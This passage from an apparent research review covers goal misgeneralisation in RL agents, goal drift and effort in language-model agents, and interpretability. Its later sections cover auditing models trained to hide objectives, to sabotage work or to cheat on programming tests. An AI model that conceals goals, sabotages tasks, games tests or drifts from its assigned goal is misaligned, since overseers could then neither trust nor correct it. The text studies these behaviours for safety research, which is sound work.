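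On ordinary levels, the coin appeared to raise the network's estimate, which might suggest that the agent wanted it. When jbkjr and Langosco tested the same agent on levels where the coin had been moved, it ran past the coin, as their own agent had. The coin generally no longer raised the estimate, and none of the groups of activations they found detected coins independently of their surroundings. Jacob Hilton, who coauthored *Understanding RL Vision*, gave two possible reasons in a comment. The network might respond less to a coin in an unfamiliar place, or it might respond as usual but give the coin less weight. He thought both were probably involved. He also noted that the test levels came from a slightly different version of the game, so they were less familiar to the agent than the experimenters had realised.

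Langosco and colleagues found a further complication in their own agent, which had the same two outputs. Across 950 images, its estimate of future reward was much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference. The estimate comes from the "critic", a part of the network that helps to train the "actor", which chooses the actions. To test whether the two had learned the same proxy, the researchers made the end wall permeable. The critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, so an agent that followed it should have stopped there or come back. Instead, the actor ran through all 114 times it reached the wall.

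The actor's behaviour therefore fits "move right" better than "reach the wall". It also shows that researchers can find what looks like a goal inside a network and still mispredict its behaviour, because a different part of the network controls the actions. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) studies the same question in the maze agent by changing its activations.

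### How much variety is enough

The early experiments mostly used training levels in which the proxy worked perfectly. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when the proxy occasionally fails. They call a level "distinguishing" if pursuing the proxy there can reduce the agent's reward. If one level in 100 is distinguishing and the maximum reward per level is 1, an agent that always pursues the proxy perfectly loses at most 0.01 per level on average. Training that stops within 0.01 of the best possible average reward may therefore produce such an agent.

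They tested this in three grid games. With ordinary training, agents in two of the games, one with cheese in a corner and the other a version of keys and chests, pursued the proxy until about 10 per cent of levels distinguished it from the intended goal. In the third game, where the cheese usually lay on a dish, 1 per cent was enough. The 2 per cent that worked in CoinRun therefore does not apply to every game.

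When Abdel Sadek and colleagues moved the cheese around a single maze, some agents found it in certain positions but not in others. A tester who tried only one new position could have judged the same agent a success or a failure, depending on the position.

Their remedy is to train more often on levels with high regret, which is the difference between the best possible reward and the reward the agent earns. An agent that runs to an empty corner has high regret whenever the cheese is elsewhere, so these levels come up more often, even if nobody has identified the proxy. In the corner game, every version of this method worked when only 1 per cent of the original levels were distinguishing. The strongest version worked in all three games at every nonzero share they tried, down to one level in 100,000. However, it used the exact best reward for each level, which trainers usually don't know. In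 keys and chests, one version that had to estimate regret did worse than ordinary training.

A tester could use the same idea to search for revealing situations, but high regret alone would not show that an agent has the wrong goal. An agent that gets lost also has high regret, so the tester would still have to look at what the agent does instead.

### Predicting which goal an agent will learn

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves a general version of the problem. Suppose two goals have the same best policies in all the training conditions, but pursuing one of them in other conditions leads to very bad results by the standard of the other. If training may produce any capable agent that does well in the training conditions, it may produce one with the wrong goal. The proof shows only that this can happen. Shah and colleagues note that their examples give little evidence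 of how likely the failure is in practice, because they designed many of them to produce it.

In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) tried to predict which goal an agent would learn. They trained 108 agents to find objects such as red crosses or black rings in mazes. Twelve agents were trained on one object, and 96 on one object and then another. They then had each agent choose 100 times between each possible pair of 24 objects, some with unfamiliar colours or shapes.

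The choices were fairly coherent. Brown and Young used three-quarters of the pairs to score each object for each agent, and the scores predicted the more frequent choice in about 90 per cent of the remaining pairs. Shape usually mattered more than colour, unlike in the test with the yellow gem. Agents also continued to favour features of their first target after training on the second.

To explain these patterns, Brown and Young model an object's value as the sum of the values of its features. Training raises the target's value to a fixed level, and features the network picks up more easily get more of the increase. Suppose the fixed level is 5, all features start at 0, and shape gets four times as much of any increase as colour.

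| Training | Value of "cross" | Value of "blue" | Value of "red" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue cross only | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Red cross only | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Blue cross, then red cross | 4.8 | 1 | 0.2 |

In the last row, the red cross is already worth 4 when the second stage begins, because the agent values crosses. Only 1 unit is left to add, and "red" gets 0.2 of it. The agent therefore ends up valuing blue more than red, even though its most recent target was red. An observer who knew only about the last stage of training would expect it to value red more.

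The full model also allows training on one feature to change the value of another. With 57 fitted parameters, it predicted the choices of 298 agents, including some that had trained with distracting objects in the maze. A version fitted only to agents with one stage of training also predicted the choices of agents with two stages. However, a version that left out the order of the stages did almost as well, so order explains only a small part of the differences between agents.

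Brown and Young trained only one agent for each sequence of targets. They argue that the many related sequences serve a similar purpose to repeating the training with different random seeds. That should make the general patterns fairly reliable, but predictions about a single agent are less reliable, because a new seed easily changed the preference for colour or shape in the earlier study. The scores may also partly reflect which objects the network detects most easily. All the agents used the same kind of network and training algorithm, and none had more than two stages of training.

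## Effort, persistence and consistency in language model agents

Langosco and colleagues had to infer from their coin agent's behaviour what it was pursuing. With a language model agent, which issues commands as well as writing text, experimenters can state the goal in the prompt. They can then measure how fully the agent uses its abilities to reach that goal, whether it keeps pursuing the goal during a long task, and whether repeated attempts fail in the same way.

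### Performance as a share of ability

Unlike MEG, the measure in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* takes an agent's abilities into account. Tom Everitt and his coauthors estimate what the agent could achieve if it fully used the abilities it shows on simpler tasks. Their measure, capability-conditioned goal-directedness (GD), is

GD = (R_actual − R_random) / (R_ceiling − R_random)

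where R_actual is the agent's average result, R_random is the average result of acting at random, and R_ceiling is the estimate of what its abilities allow. A GD of 1 means that the agent makes full use of its abilities, and 0 means that it does no better than chance. A negative score means that it does worse than chance, and a score above 1 means that the researchers underestimated its abilities.

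The agents worked in a simulated world of three to five blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm high. They acted by writing commands, for example to measure a block or stack it on another. Each measurement had a random error with a standard deviation of 10 per cent of the block's height. The prompt described this error and stated that the agent could measure as often as it liked.

| Task | What the agent has to do | Abilities tested separately |
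|---|---|---|
| Information Gathering | Build the tallest possible tower from two blocks of unknown height | Estimating a block's height |
| Cognitive Effort | Divide blocks of known height into two towers so that the lower one is as high as possible | Listing arrangements, working out their heights and choosing the best |
| Plan and Execute | Build those two towers, despite a 20 per cent chance that a command has a random effect and a 20 per cent chance of a distracting passage from Wikipedia | The same three, plus building a requested arrangement |
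| Combined | Do the same with blocks of unknown height | All five |

To find the ceiling for Information Gathering, the researchers first asked the model only to estimate the height of one block, and recorded its errors over many trials. A simulation then took the blocks' true heights from a real run, added a randomly chosen recorded error to each, and stacked the two blocks that appeared tallest. The ceiling is the average true height of 10,000 such towers.

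Suppose there are four blocks, with heights of 9.5, 8.5, 6.5 and 5.5 cm. Two blocks picked at random make a tower of 15 cm on average, and the two tallest make one of 18 cm. If the model estimates heights well enough to always find the two tallest, the best average it can achieve is 18 cm. If its actual towers average 16.5 cm, its goal-directedness (GD) is (16.5 − 15) / (18 − 15) = 0.5.

A model that is worse at measuring might sometimes measure the 8.5 cm block as 7 cm and the 6.5 cm block as 7.3 cm, and so build a tower of only 16 cm. If these mistakes lower its ceiling to 17 cm, the same average of 16.5 cm gives it a GD of 0.75. An agent can therefore score 1 on a task it does imperfectly.

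The simulations for the other tasks combine more abilities. For Plan and Execute, the simulated agent considers only as many arrangements as the real model could generate, and its estimates of their heights are off by as much as the real model's were. It then makes the real model's typical mistakes when choosing and building one.

### What the models left undone

The researchers queried eight models in March and April 2025: GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-3.5 Turbo from OpenAI; Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Haiku from Anthropic; and Gemini 2.0 Flash, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Flash from Google DeepMind. They ran each model with 30 random seeds on every task and subtask, for each number of blocks. They also tried reasoning models, which reason at length in writing before they answer, but these often made up the environment's responses.

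Most of the models fell short of full goal-directedness, especially when they had to gather information. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. They seemed to fall slightly short on Information Gathering and the Combined task, but the gap was too small to be sure.

Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was the first step of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run of the Combined task, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once and wrote that it should probably take more measurements, but went ahead without them and built a poor arrangement.

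A model's goal-directedness (GD) often differed from its performance. No model did Plan and Execute perfectly, but Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet still had very high GD because they built about as well during the full task as in a separate test of building alone. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o built almost perfectly in the separate test but did no better than the others on the full task, so their GD was lower.

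Language models often do worse as a conversation gets longer, which might explain why they measured less carefully in the larger tasks. To test this, the researchers took the Gemini models through the subtasks one by one in a single conversation at least as long as the original task. The models generally did better than when they had to manage the whole task themselves, so conversation length doesn't fully explain the problem, although Gemini 1.5 Flash did worse in some of the longer conversations.

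The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, which suggests that goal-directedness is partly a property of the model. But all four tasks involve stacking blocks, and three are versions of the same puzzle. The researchers would like to test hundreds of tasks in dozens of domains.

In one test of persistence, the agent had to build a tower from 15 blocks, but the tower fell down when it reached a certain height. The agent could then rebuild it or give up. Models with higher goal-directedness were generally more inclined to rebuild, except for the Gemini models, which made up three of the eight tested. A second test counted how many measurements each model took when measuring was its only task. It ranked the models in a similar order, except for Gemini 1.5 Flash. These counts are harder to interpret because weaker models sometimes got stuck repeating the same command, so a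 high count can come from a loop as well as from effort.

Adding a line to Gemini 2.0 Flash's instructions telling it to "really go for it" improved its results on Information Gathering, while adding "your answer doesn't matter, so why bother" made them worse. Both effects were strongest with five blocks. Even with encouragement, the model stayed well below its ceiling.

### What GD assumes

GD relies on the assumption that short subtasks need less goal-directedness than long tasks. A model that took only one measurement in both the subtasks and the full task would have a low ceiling and a GD close to 1, as would a model that deliberately did badly in the subtasks. The researchers argue that their results support the assumption, because otherwise the models would have shown no shortfall beyond the effect of longer conversations. The extra shortfall is good evidence that the subtasks brought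 out more of the models' ability than the full tasks did, but they may not have brought out all of it, so the true shortfall may be larger.

The agent must also understand how the subtasks fit together, or poor planning will look like a lack of effort. The models' written reasoning nearly always described a sensible approach. But in the three tasks with two towers, some models needed a hint that the first arrangement they thought of might not be the best.

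Finally, GD measures only how well an agent pursues the goal in the prompt. A developer may also have trained the model to keep its answers short and finish promptly. If so, a model that stops measuring early may be giving up some accuracy for speed, and its low GD would result from pursuing both goals rather than from a lack of goal-directedness.

### Drifting from a goal

An agent that starts by working hard towards a goal may not keep to it. In *Technical Report*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) studied "goal drift", an agent's tendency to move away from its original goal over time. They put language models in charge of a simulated investment fund. In the system prompt, which contains the standing instructions for a conversation, they told the agent either to maximise profit or to minimise the emissions of the companies it invested in. Each stock suited only one of these goals, so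 the agent's trades showed which goal it was serving. Real use rarely produces such a clear record, and in their 2026 incident reports developers inferred from transcripts what an agent was pursuing.

The agent traded for 30 simulated quarters while it received news of more successful competitors and emails from dissatisfied investors. These messages contained arguments for the other goal but no instruction to adopt it. Once the agent began to buy the wrong stocks, it also received articles praising its new direction.

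Arike and colleagues scored drift by comparing runs with and without this pressure. If an agent put 80 per cent of its budget into the right stocks without pressure and 60 per cent with it, its drift score was 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, with 20 random seeds each.

All four models drifted when the prompt simply stated the goal. Scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 when the goal was profit and from 0.25 to 0.37 when it was low emissions. Adding to the prompt that this was the agent's "one and only goal" reduced drift significantly in every case.

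With the simple profit prompt, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o scored above 0.9 for goal drift, although they were the more capable models. They may have been acting on their training rather than losing track of their goal. Developers train such models to be helpful, honest and harmless, and messages that appealed to these aims were more effective than blunt demands. A model that buys greener stocks after reading about polluted groundwater may therefore have drifted from the prompt's goal towards one it already had. Arike and colleagues could not tell whether the models preferred low emissions or the messages in favour of them were more persuasive.

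Consistent behaviour can also be misleading evidence that an agent is pursuing a goal. An agent that bought the right stocks in the first quarter can keep buying them by copying its earlier moves, just as a mouse can reach the cheese by always turning right. A better test requires the agent to change its behaviour. Arike and colleagues told an agent to pursue profit as a temporary step towards its real goal of low emissions. The agent had to notice when the fund had met a target, such as $5 billion in assets, and then switch to pursuing low emissions.

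In 240 runs, some with a first phase of 64 quarters and more than 90,000 tokens, Claude 3.5 Sonnet never drifted in what it bought after the switch, though in the hardest runs it kept a few stocks that it should have sold. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after a first phase of only 16 quarters. The models were generally more likely to keep the wrong stocks than to buy more of them.

Arike and colleagues then altered the first phase to find out why agents drifted:

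- They replaced it with a single message of the same length that repeated one token. Most drift scores fell sharply, so the distance from the original instructions was not the main cause.
- They replaced the agent's replies with random strings. The more of these the conversation contained, the more the agent drifted, which suggests that it was continuing the pattern of its earlier replies. Most of the correlations with the original drift scores were not statistically significant, so they call this evidence suggestive.
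- They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o mini continue each other's runs. GPT-4o mini drifted less when it took over from Claude, and Claude drifted in its purchases for the first time when it took over from GPT-4o mini. Most of these differences were not significant either.

### Inheriting another agent's drift

In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with GPT-5.1, GPT-5-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B. They tested Claude and Gemini with and without extended reasoning. They used ten seeds and a more explicit prompt than the original. Their score is 0 when the whole portfolio suits the assigned goal and 1 when none of it does.

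With profit as the goal, the newer models showed almost no drift over 30 quarters of pressure, while GPT-4o mini still drifted. Menon and colleagues also had each newer model continue a run in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted. Only the two GPT-5 models consistently restored the portfolio. The reasoning versions of Claude and Gemini seemed to identify the right goal but often failed to restore the portfolio, and Qwen3 and the standard version of Gemini generally drifted further.

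The takeover was harder when GPT-4o mini had first spent 32 quarters on a temporary goal. Only GPT-5.1 then consistently returned to zero drift within ten quarters. Most of the others put new money into the right stocks but kept the wrong ones they had inherited. Menon and colleagues count this as drift because the prompt explicitly told the agent to use its whole budget, including current holdings. In the simpler takeover, GPT-5-mini drifted without this instruction but recovered fully with it. Some apparent drift may therefore come from misunderstanding what the goal requires.

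In another test, the researchers changed the goal in the system prompt from profit to low emissions after 15 quarters. Qwen3 and the standard version of Claude consistently kept pursuing profit. The GPT and Gemini models switched immediately, and the reasoning version of Claude usually switched too. Qwen3 and the standard Claude could have scored perfectly for persistence if the goal had stayed the same, which again shows why persistence alone is weak evidence of a goal.

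A model's tendency to follow the system prompt over other messages was a poor predictor of its resistance to drift in tests by Menon and colleagues. They put a profit goal in the system prompt, then added a user message asking for low emissions. The GPT-5 models followed the system prompt in every run. Qwen3 followed it the next most often, despite having drifted in other tests, while the Gemini models usually followed the user.

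The results also depended on the environment. In a simulated emergency room, the system prompt told the agent to put insured patients first, while patient deaths and messages from the administration pushed it to treat the sickest first. When the models took over from GPT-4o mini under this pressure, only Qwen3 showed notable drift. Menon and colleagues suspect that sorting a queue is easier than managing a portfolio. With only two similar environments tested, it is hard to know how often agents would inherit drift elsewhere.

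All these experiments use goals given in a prompt. The most concerning goals for safety are those a model acquires in training and might hide, and Arike and colleagues recommend studying these next. Prompted goals are still relevant, since a model that can pursue an assigned goal through a long task could probably use the same abilities to pursue one of its own. But developers train models to follow instructions, so steady work towards an assigned goal is little evidence that a model has goals of its own.

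### Systematic and random errors

A system that pursues the wrong goal should tend to fail in the same way each time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, use this idea to ask whether AI failures look more like the pursuit of an unintended goal or like random mistakes. They give a model the same question many times and split its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

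Bias measures how far the model's average answer is from the correct one, and variance measures how much its answers differ from each other. "Error-incoherence" is variance divided by total error. It is 0 if the model always makes the same mistake, and approaches 1 as the average answer approaches the correct one while individual answers still vary.

The table applies one version of the measure to a multiple-choice question whose correct answer is A. Each answer is a list of four numbers, with 1 for the chosen option and 0 for the rest. The error is the squared distance from the correct list, so it is 0 for a right answer and 2 for a wrong one.

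| Answers over many attempts | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always B | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| B, C and D equally often | 1.33 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| All four equally often | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| A nine times in ten, otherwise B | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.9 |

The model in the last row has the highest error-incoherence, even though all its mistakes are the same. If B were a harmful action that served a hidden goal, the model would take it one time in ten, and nearly all of its error would count as random under this measure.

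Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 models on science and general knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about safety. They usually collected at least 30 answers to each question. In one extreme case, Claude Sonnet 4 switched between two answers on almost every attempt when asked about being disconnected, so anyone who asked only once could have inferred a preference that the next answer contradicted.

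Across all the tasks, error-incoherence was higher on questions that the models reasoned about for longer. Since harder questions usually take more reasoning, the researchers also compared answers to the same question. Answers with more reasoning than the median for that question were more incoherent than those with less, although their accuracy was similar. In the programming tasks, the same was true of attempts with more actions.

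The effect of model size was less clear. The errors of larger Qwen3 models were less incoherent on easy questions, but on the hardest ones incoherence stayed the same or rose, though this trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained small networks, with 47,000 to 5 million weights, to imitate an algorithm that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a curved surface. As these networks got larger, bias fell faster than variance. They interpret this as the networks learning the right objective sooner than they learn to pursue it reliably.

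Averaging several answers made errors less incoherent. With o4-mini, variance was inversely proportional to the number of answers averaged, while bias stayed about the same. An agent that acts in the world often can't use this method, because it can't undo its first attempt and try again.

### Disputes over incoherence

Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of advanced AI may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a goal nobody trained for. RobertM's forum post *Anthropic's “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* objects that their definition of incoherence has little to do with the usual one. By their definition, a broken model that always gives the same answer is perfectly coherent. He also argues that the small networks' systematic errors came from a lack of ability, so they aren't evidence about a tendency to pursue the wrong goal. This is a serious problem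 for interpreting bias as pursuit of a wrong goal, since a model that has learned the wrong date for an event also makes a systematic error.

RobertM also disputed the emphasis on larger models being more incoherent, since incoherence stayed the same or fell with size in most of the experiments. The researchers accepted several criticisms. They replaced "incoherence" with the narrower term "error-incoherence", and their revised blog post describes its relationship with model intelligence as inconsistent. In the comments on RobertM's post, one of them still defended the result about longer reasoning as extremely robust. He also argued that a deceptive model would consistently achieve an outcome its developers didn't want, so its errors would be measured as bias. The last row of the table is a counterexample, because a model that acts on a hidden goal only occasionally would have high error-incoherence.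 Another commenter pointed out that the best strategy in many games is to vary moves at random, so even an expert player could look incoherent.

*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* offers a different explanation for the result about longer reasoning. A short argument may plausibly support only one or two options in a multiple-choice question, while a long one could support any of them. Longer reasoning would then lead to more varied answers because of the question, whichever model was answering it. Comparing short and long answers to the same question can't rule this out. The explanation applies less obviously to the programming tasks, which have no options to choose from.

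The measure also requires a known correct answer, because bias is the distance from that answer. Hägele and colleagues acknowledge that this limits what they can measure about open-ended goals or hidden objectives. When they removed the answer options from the safety questions, they could measure how much a model's answers varied, but not whether the answers leaned towards an unwanted goal.

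## Finding where a network represents its goal

Tests of effort and drift start from a goal the experimenter wrote into the prompt. When nobody knows the goal, researchers can look for it in the network's activations. This is easiest when the suspected goal is a place or an object, because researchers can move it and see which activations change.

### Eleven channels that follow the cheese

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, by Ulisse Mini and colleagues, examines one of the maze agents that Langosco and colleagues trained. During this agent's training, the cheese was somewhere in the top-right 5 × 5 squares of each maze. The network has 3.5 million weights and receives a picture of the maze. About halfway through the network, its activations form 128 "channels", each a 16 × 16 grid that works roughly as a map of the picture. The researchers moved the cheese, inspected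 the channels by eye, and found 11 in which the high activations moved with the cheese.

To test whether the network used these channels, the researchers replaced the channels' activations with ones recorded in another maze. If the channels affect behaviour only by carrying the cheese's position, the swap should make no difference when the cheese is in the same place in both mazes. When it is in different places, the network should act as if the cheese had moved. They checked the network's most probable move at the "decision square", where the route to the cheese leaves the route to the top right corner. Across 200 mazes, the swap changed this move 40 per cent of the time when the cheese was in different places and 11 per cent of the time when it was in the same place.

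The 11 per cent suggests that the channels carry more than the cheese's position. Another test replaced the channels' values with those from another maze and measured the average change in the network's action probabilities over every open square of 30 mazes. For the cheese channels, the change was 1.26 per cent when the other maze was chosen at random and 0.88 per cent when its cheese was in the same place. For 11 other channels picked at random, the figures were 0.54 and 0.60 per cent, so the cheese's position made a clear difference only in the cheese channels. Mini and colleagues still thought the difference was somewhat smaller than it should be if those channels carried only the cheese's position.

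### Why a readable goal may not be the network's goal

A network given a picture of a maze may encode information about the cheese whether or not its goal is to reach the cheese. Suppose three networks each have a channel that encodes the cheese's location. The cheese is on the right, and researchers edit the channel in each network so that it encodes a location on the left.

| Network | Move before the edit | Move after the edit |
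|---|---|---|
| Seeks the cheese | Right | Left |
| Avoids the cheese | Left | Right |
| Turns right out of habit | Right | Right |

A probe could read the cheese's position equally well in all three, but the edit gives a different result for each.

Another weakness of probes is that they may compute the answer themselves. The cheese's position is in the picture, so a powerful enough classifier could compute it from activations that are little more than a copy of the picture. For this reason, *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compares its probes with a baseline. Arghal and colleagues use probes to look for goal-relevant information in a language model agent.

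Interventions can mislead too. An edit may produce activations that never occur in normal use, and we may learn little from the network's response about how it usually works. Swapping in activations from a real maze reduces this risk, though they may still combine with the network's other activations in an unusual way.

### Redirecting the network

Mini and colleagues also edited the channels by hand. They set a single activation in one cheese channel, out of 32,768 activations at that point in the network, to a large positive value. The network often went to the part of the maze that matched the edited activation and ignored the real cheese.

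To measure how reliable this was, they removed the cheese and targeted each square of a maze in turn. They scored each attempt by the geometric mean of the probabilities of the moves on the shortest route:

score = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₜ)^(1/t)

where pᵢ is the probability of the correct move at step i and t is the number of steps. In 13 × 13 mazes, the score averaged 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. Choosing among the five available actions at random would score 0.2. But a score of 0.647 on a ten-step route means that the network has only about a 1.3 per cent chance (0.647¹⁰) of making every move correctly. It can still arrive after a wrong move, so this understates how often it reaches the target.

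The edits worked best for squares near the route from the start, at the bottom left, to the top right corner. They worked less well for squares further from that route, but still made the network more likely to go there than it was without them. Placing real cheese on the square worked better than any of the edits. Mini and colleagues conclude that the network has other ways of tracking cheese that they did not find.

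### One network with several goals

In about 5,000 mazes where this agent had to choose between the cheese and the corner, it reached the cheese 71 per cent of the time. Mini and colleagues could predict with 82 per cent accuracy whether it would reach the cheese from three distances: from the cheese to the corner, from the decision square to the cheese in a straight line, and from the decision square to the cheese in steps. The agent was generally more likely to go for cheese that was closer. The researchers conclude that it has more than one goal and that the maze affects which one it pursues.

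A single reward function might explain much of the same behaviour. An agent that values both the cheese and the corner, and discounts later rewards, will also choose the cheese when it is close and the corner when the cheese is far away. Amin and Singh's example of an agent that values two squares works this way. Straight-line distance could help distinguish the two explanations, because the choices of an agent that discounts rewards should depend only on the number of steps to each reward. For example, cheese just behind a wall may be two squares away in a straight line but twenty steps by the shortest route. Straight-line distance did help predict the agent's choices, but this is weak evidence against the single reward function, because leaving it out reduced accuracy only from 82.4 to 81.7 per cent.

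Other edits affected the two apparent goals separately. The researchers recorded the network's activations in a maze with and without cheese, and called the difference the "cheese vector". Subtracting it made the network much less likely to head for the cheese. They made a "top-right vector" by comparing activations in a maze and in a version whose path reached further into the top-right corner. Adding this vector made the network more likely to head for the corner, and making both edits together produced both effects.

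However, adding the cheese vector did not make the network more likely to seek cheese, and subtracting the top-right vector did not make it less likely to seek the corner. The vectors therefore don't set how strongly the network pursues each goal. In most of the examples the researchers examined, subtracting the cheese vector had the same effect as hiding the cheese. A cheese vector from one maze worked in another only if the cheese was within about two squares of the same position. The vector seems mainly to carry information about where the cheese is, which is closer to a belief than a desire. The experiments show that this information guides the network towards cheese, but not that the network separately represents cheese as its goal.

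### A classifier that needs no candidate goal

Mini and colleagues knew what to look for, since the cheese was the intended goal. Xu and Rivera's classifier doesn't need a suspected goal, because it only guesses which of two procedures generated a policy. They used three procedures in all:

| Procedure | How it generates a policy |
|---|---|
| Random policy | Picks an action at random for each state |
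| Random reward | Gives every state or transition a random reward, then finds a near-optimal policy |
| Sparse reward | Does the same but gives almost no reward except in a few places |

A policy's goal-directedness is the ratio of its probability under two of these procedures. For example,

G(π) = P(π | random reward) / P(π | random policy)

The small MDPs in the experiments had 10 states and 4 actions, so there are 4¹⁰ possible policies, or about a million. The random procedure therefore produces any given policy about once in a million tries. If the random-reward procedure produces that policy four times in a million, G is 4.

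The classifier's output gives an estimate of this ratio. Suppose each policy is equally likely to come from either procedure, and the classifier outputs the probability p that it came from the random-reward procedure. By Bayes' rule, G = p / (1 − p). For the policy in the example, a perfect classifier would output p = 4 / (4 + 1) = 0.8, so G = 0.8 / 0.2 = 4, as before.

The best clue to a policy's origin was whether it stayed in the same state. Every state had at least one action that led back to itself (a "self-loop"), so a random policy stayed put in at least a quarter of states on average. A policy that is optimal for some reward stays only where moving would not lead to more reward.

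The classifier failed to separate sparse-reward policies from random-reward ones in the small MDPs. This failure matters because the later experiments on Llama-2-7B rely on an analogy with that distinction.

A more complex classifier did separate the two kinds in a game where a taxi picks up and delivers a passenger. To test whether the classifiers recognised incoherent behaviour, Xu and Rivera took policies trained to play the game and changed 70 to 80 actions in each, so that the taxi got stuck in loops. The ratings stayed about the same. Xu and Rivera count this failure as evidence against their method. In another test, they changed about half of the actions that left the taxi where it was into moves, and these policies scored higher than the originals. The classifiers seem to have measured how often the taxi stayed still.

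### A goal or a trace of training

In the language model experiments, the classifier that separated one-token from every-token training was more than 70 per cent accurate. Xu and Rivera also tried it on a model trained with direct preference optimisation, which learns from pairs of better and worse responses and so gets one signal per response. The classifier labelled this model as sparsely trained about 66 per cent of the time, a result they call tentative.

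The analogy with sparse rewards is doubtful. Rewarding a mouse for only one square changes which policy is best, but training a language model on one random token does not change what the model should learn. On average, a random token moves the weights in roughly the same direction as all the tokens would, so the training is noisier and uses less of each example. The classifier could therefore be detecting how the weights changed, or how much, even if neither model has a goal. Xu and Rivera acknowledge that the classifier may be overfitting to their fine-tuning process.

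Rajcic and Søgaard object to such classifiers more generally. They argue that without an exact definition of goal-directedness, it is hard to check whether a classifier trained on examples of goal-directed systems has generalised. Their own experiment used the raw weights of small networks, so it differs considerably from Xu and Rivera's. All of Xu and Rivera's language models started as copies of the same model, so a given activation probably means something similar in each. The objection that networks can implement the same goal in different ways would be stronger against a classifier trained on one family of models and used on another, which Xu and Rivera did not test.

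The maze network partly supports this objection, since it tracked cheese in at least 11 channels and apparently elsewhere too. But the researchers still found some of these channels and used them to redirect the network.

Rajcic and Søgaard also argue that there may be no representation of the goal to find. They cite research on real mice whose brains track progress through a task, and conclude that the mice need not represent a goal explicitly to reach it. If a network works like this, a search for its goal could fail even though its behaviour is strongly goal-directed.

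### Looking for an objective that someone planted

Researchers can test these methods on a model whose goal they already know. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a language model to please the reward models that score responses in training, and to conceal this objective. Teams that did not know the objective then investigated the model. Three of the four found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

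One of the teams' techniques used sparse autoencoders, which split a model's activations into simpler features that people can try to label. The teams looked at which features were active, according to *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026). Other techniques from the same project examined the model's output. For example, an auditor can have the model write the user's next message, which may reveal things the model has learned not to say as an assistant.

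People can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes an AI agent that played it repeatedly, with access to chat, interpretability tools and the training data. A single agent found the hidden goal in 13 per cent of attempts and tended to get stuck on an early hypothesis. Running many agents in parallel and combining their findings raised this to 42 per cent. Interpretability tools and a search of the training data were key to winning, and an outside auditor who can only chat with a model has neither. The agent may do worse on other models, since Anthropic also used this game to develop it.

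Sheshadri and colleagues built a larger test with 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B. They planted each of 14 behaviours, such as secretly favouring Russia's interests, in four versions. They trained each version on either documents describing its behaviour or example conversations, then used one of two methods to train it not to confess. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each version 16 times with each set of tools. An investigation counted as a success if any of the agent's ten final guesses was right.

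| Tools in addition to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Having the model continue plain text | 58.0% |
| Having the model write the user's messages | 53.2% |
| Choosing the first words of the model's answer | 51.6% |
| Steering the model's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

In the second, third and fourth rows, a helper model wrote many different prompts for the agent. Without the helper model, the same tools were no better than ordinary chat.

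Tools that read or changed activations worked best on models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession. On these models, the tools raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent. On models with the stronger training, they lowered it by between 3 and 4 percentage points. Steering towards honesty did harm partly because the steered models admitted to faults they did not have, which misled the agent.

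In some cases the tools found relevant evidence, but the agent did not understand it. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that passed the tests without solving the problems. A sparse autoencoder found features related to the format of programming competitions, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code and usually missed the cheating. In another case, the same tool helped the agent find a bias against AI regulation in 8 of 16 runs, compared with 1 of 16 with chat alone. Two of the tools that work on the model's output did better, with 15 of 16.

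The agent only had to name a behaviour, not show that the model represented a goal. Some of the planted behaviours, such as making users emotionally attached, resemble goals, while others, such as constant flattery, could be habits. Success in this test is therefore evidence that a tool helps auditors find hidden behaviour, but weaker evidence that it can find a goal.

An audit can also succeed without looking at activations. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage work at Anthropic and mixed them with two harmless ones. An automated agent tested the models and produced about 2,100 transcripts, which a human auditor used to classify all five models correctly in under two hours. The agent's own reports and average scores revealed only one saboteur, because clear examples of sabotage got lost among the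 other transcripts. This was an easy case because the saboteurs had not learned to hide what they were doing.

### When the training method leaves the clue

Szablewski and colleagues tested whether planted behaviours are unusually easy to read from activations. They trained small language models to have one of three harmless quirks: treating false claims about baking cakes as true, favouring Italian food, or mentioning submarines in military contexts. They used several training methods and adjusted them so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often.

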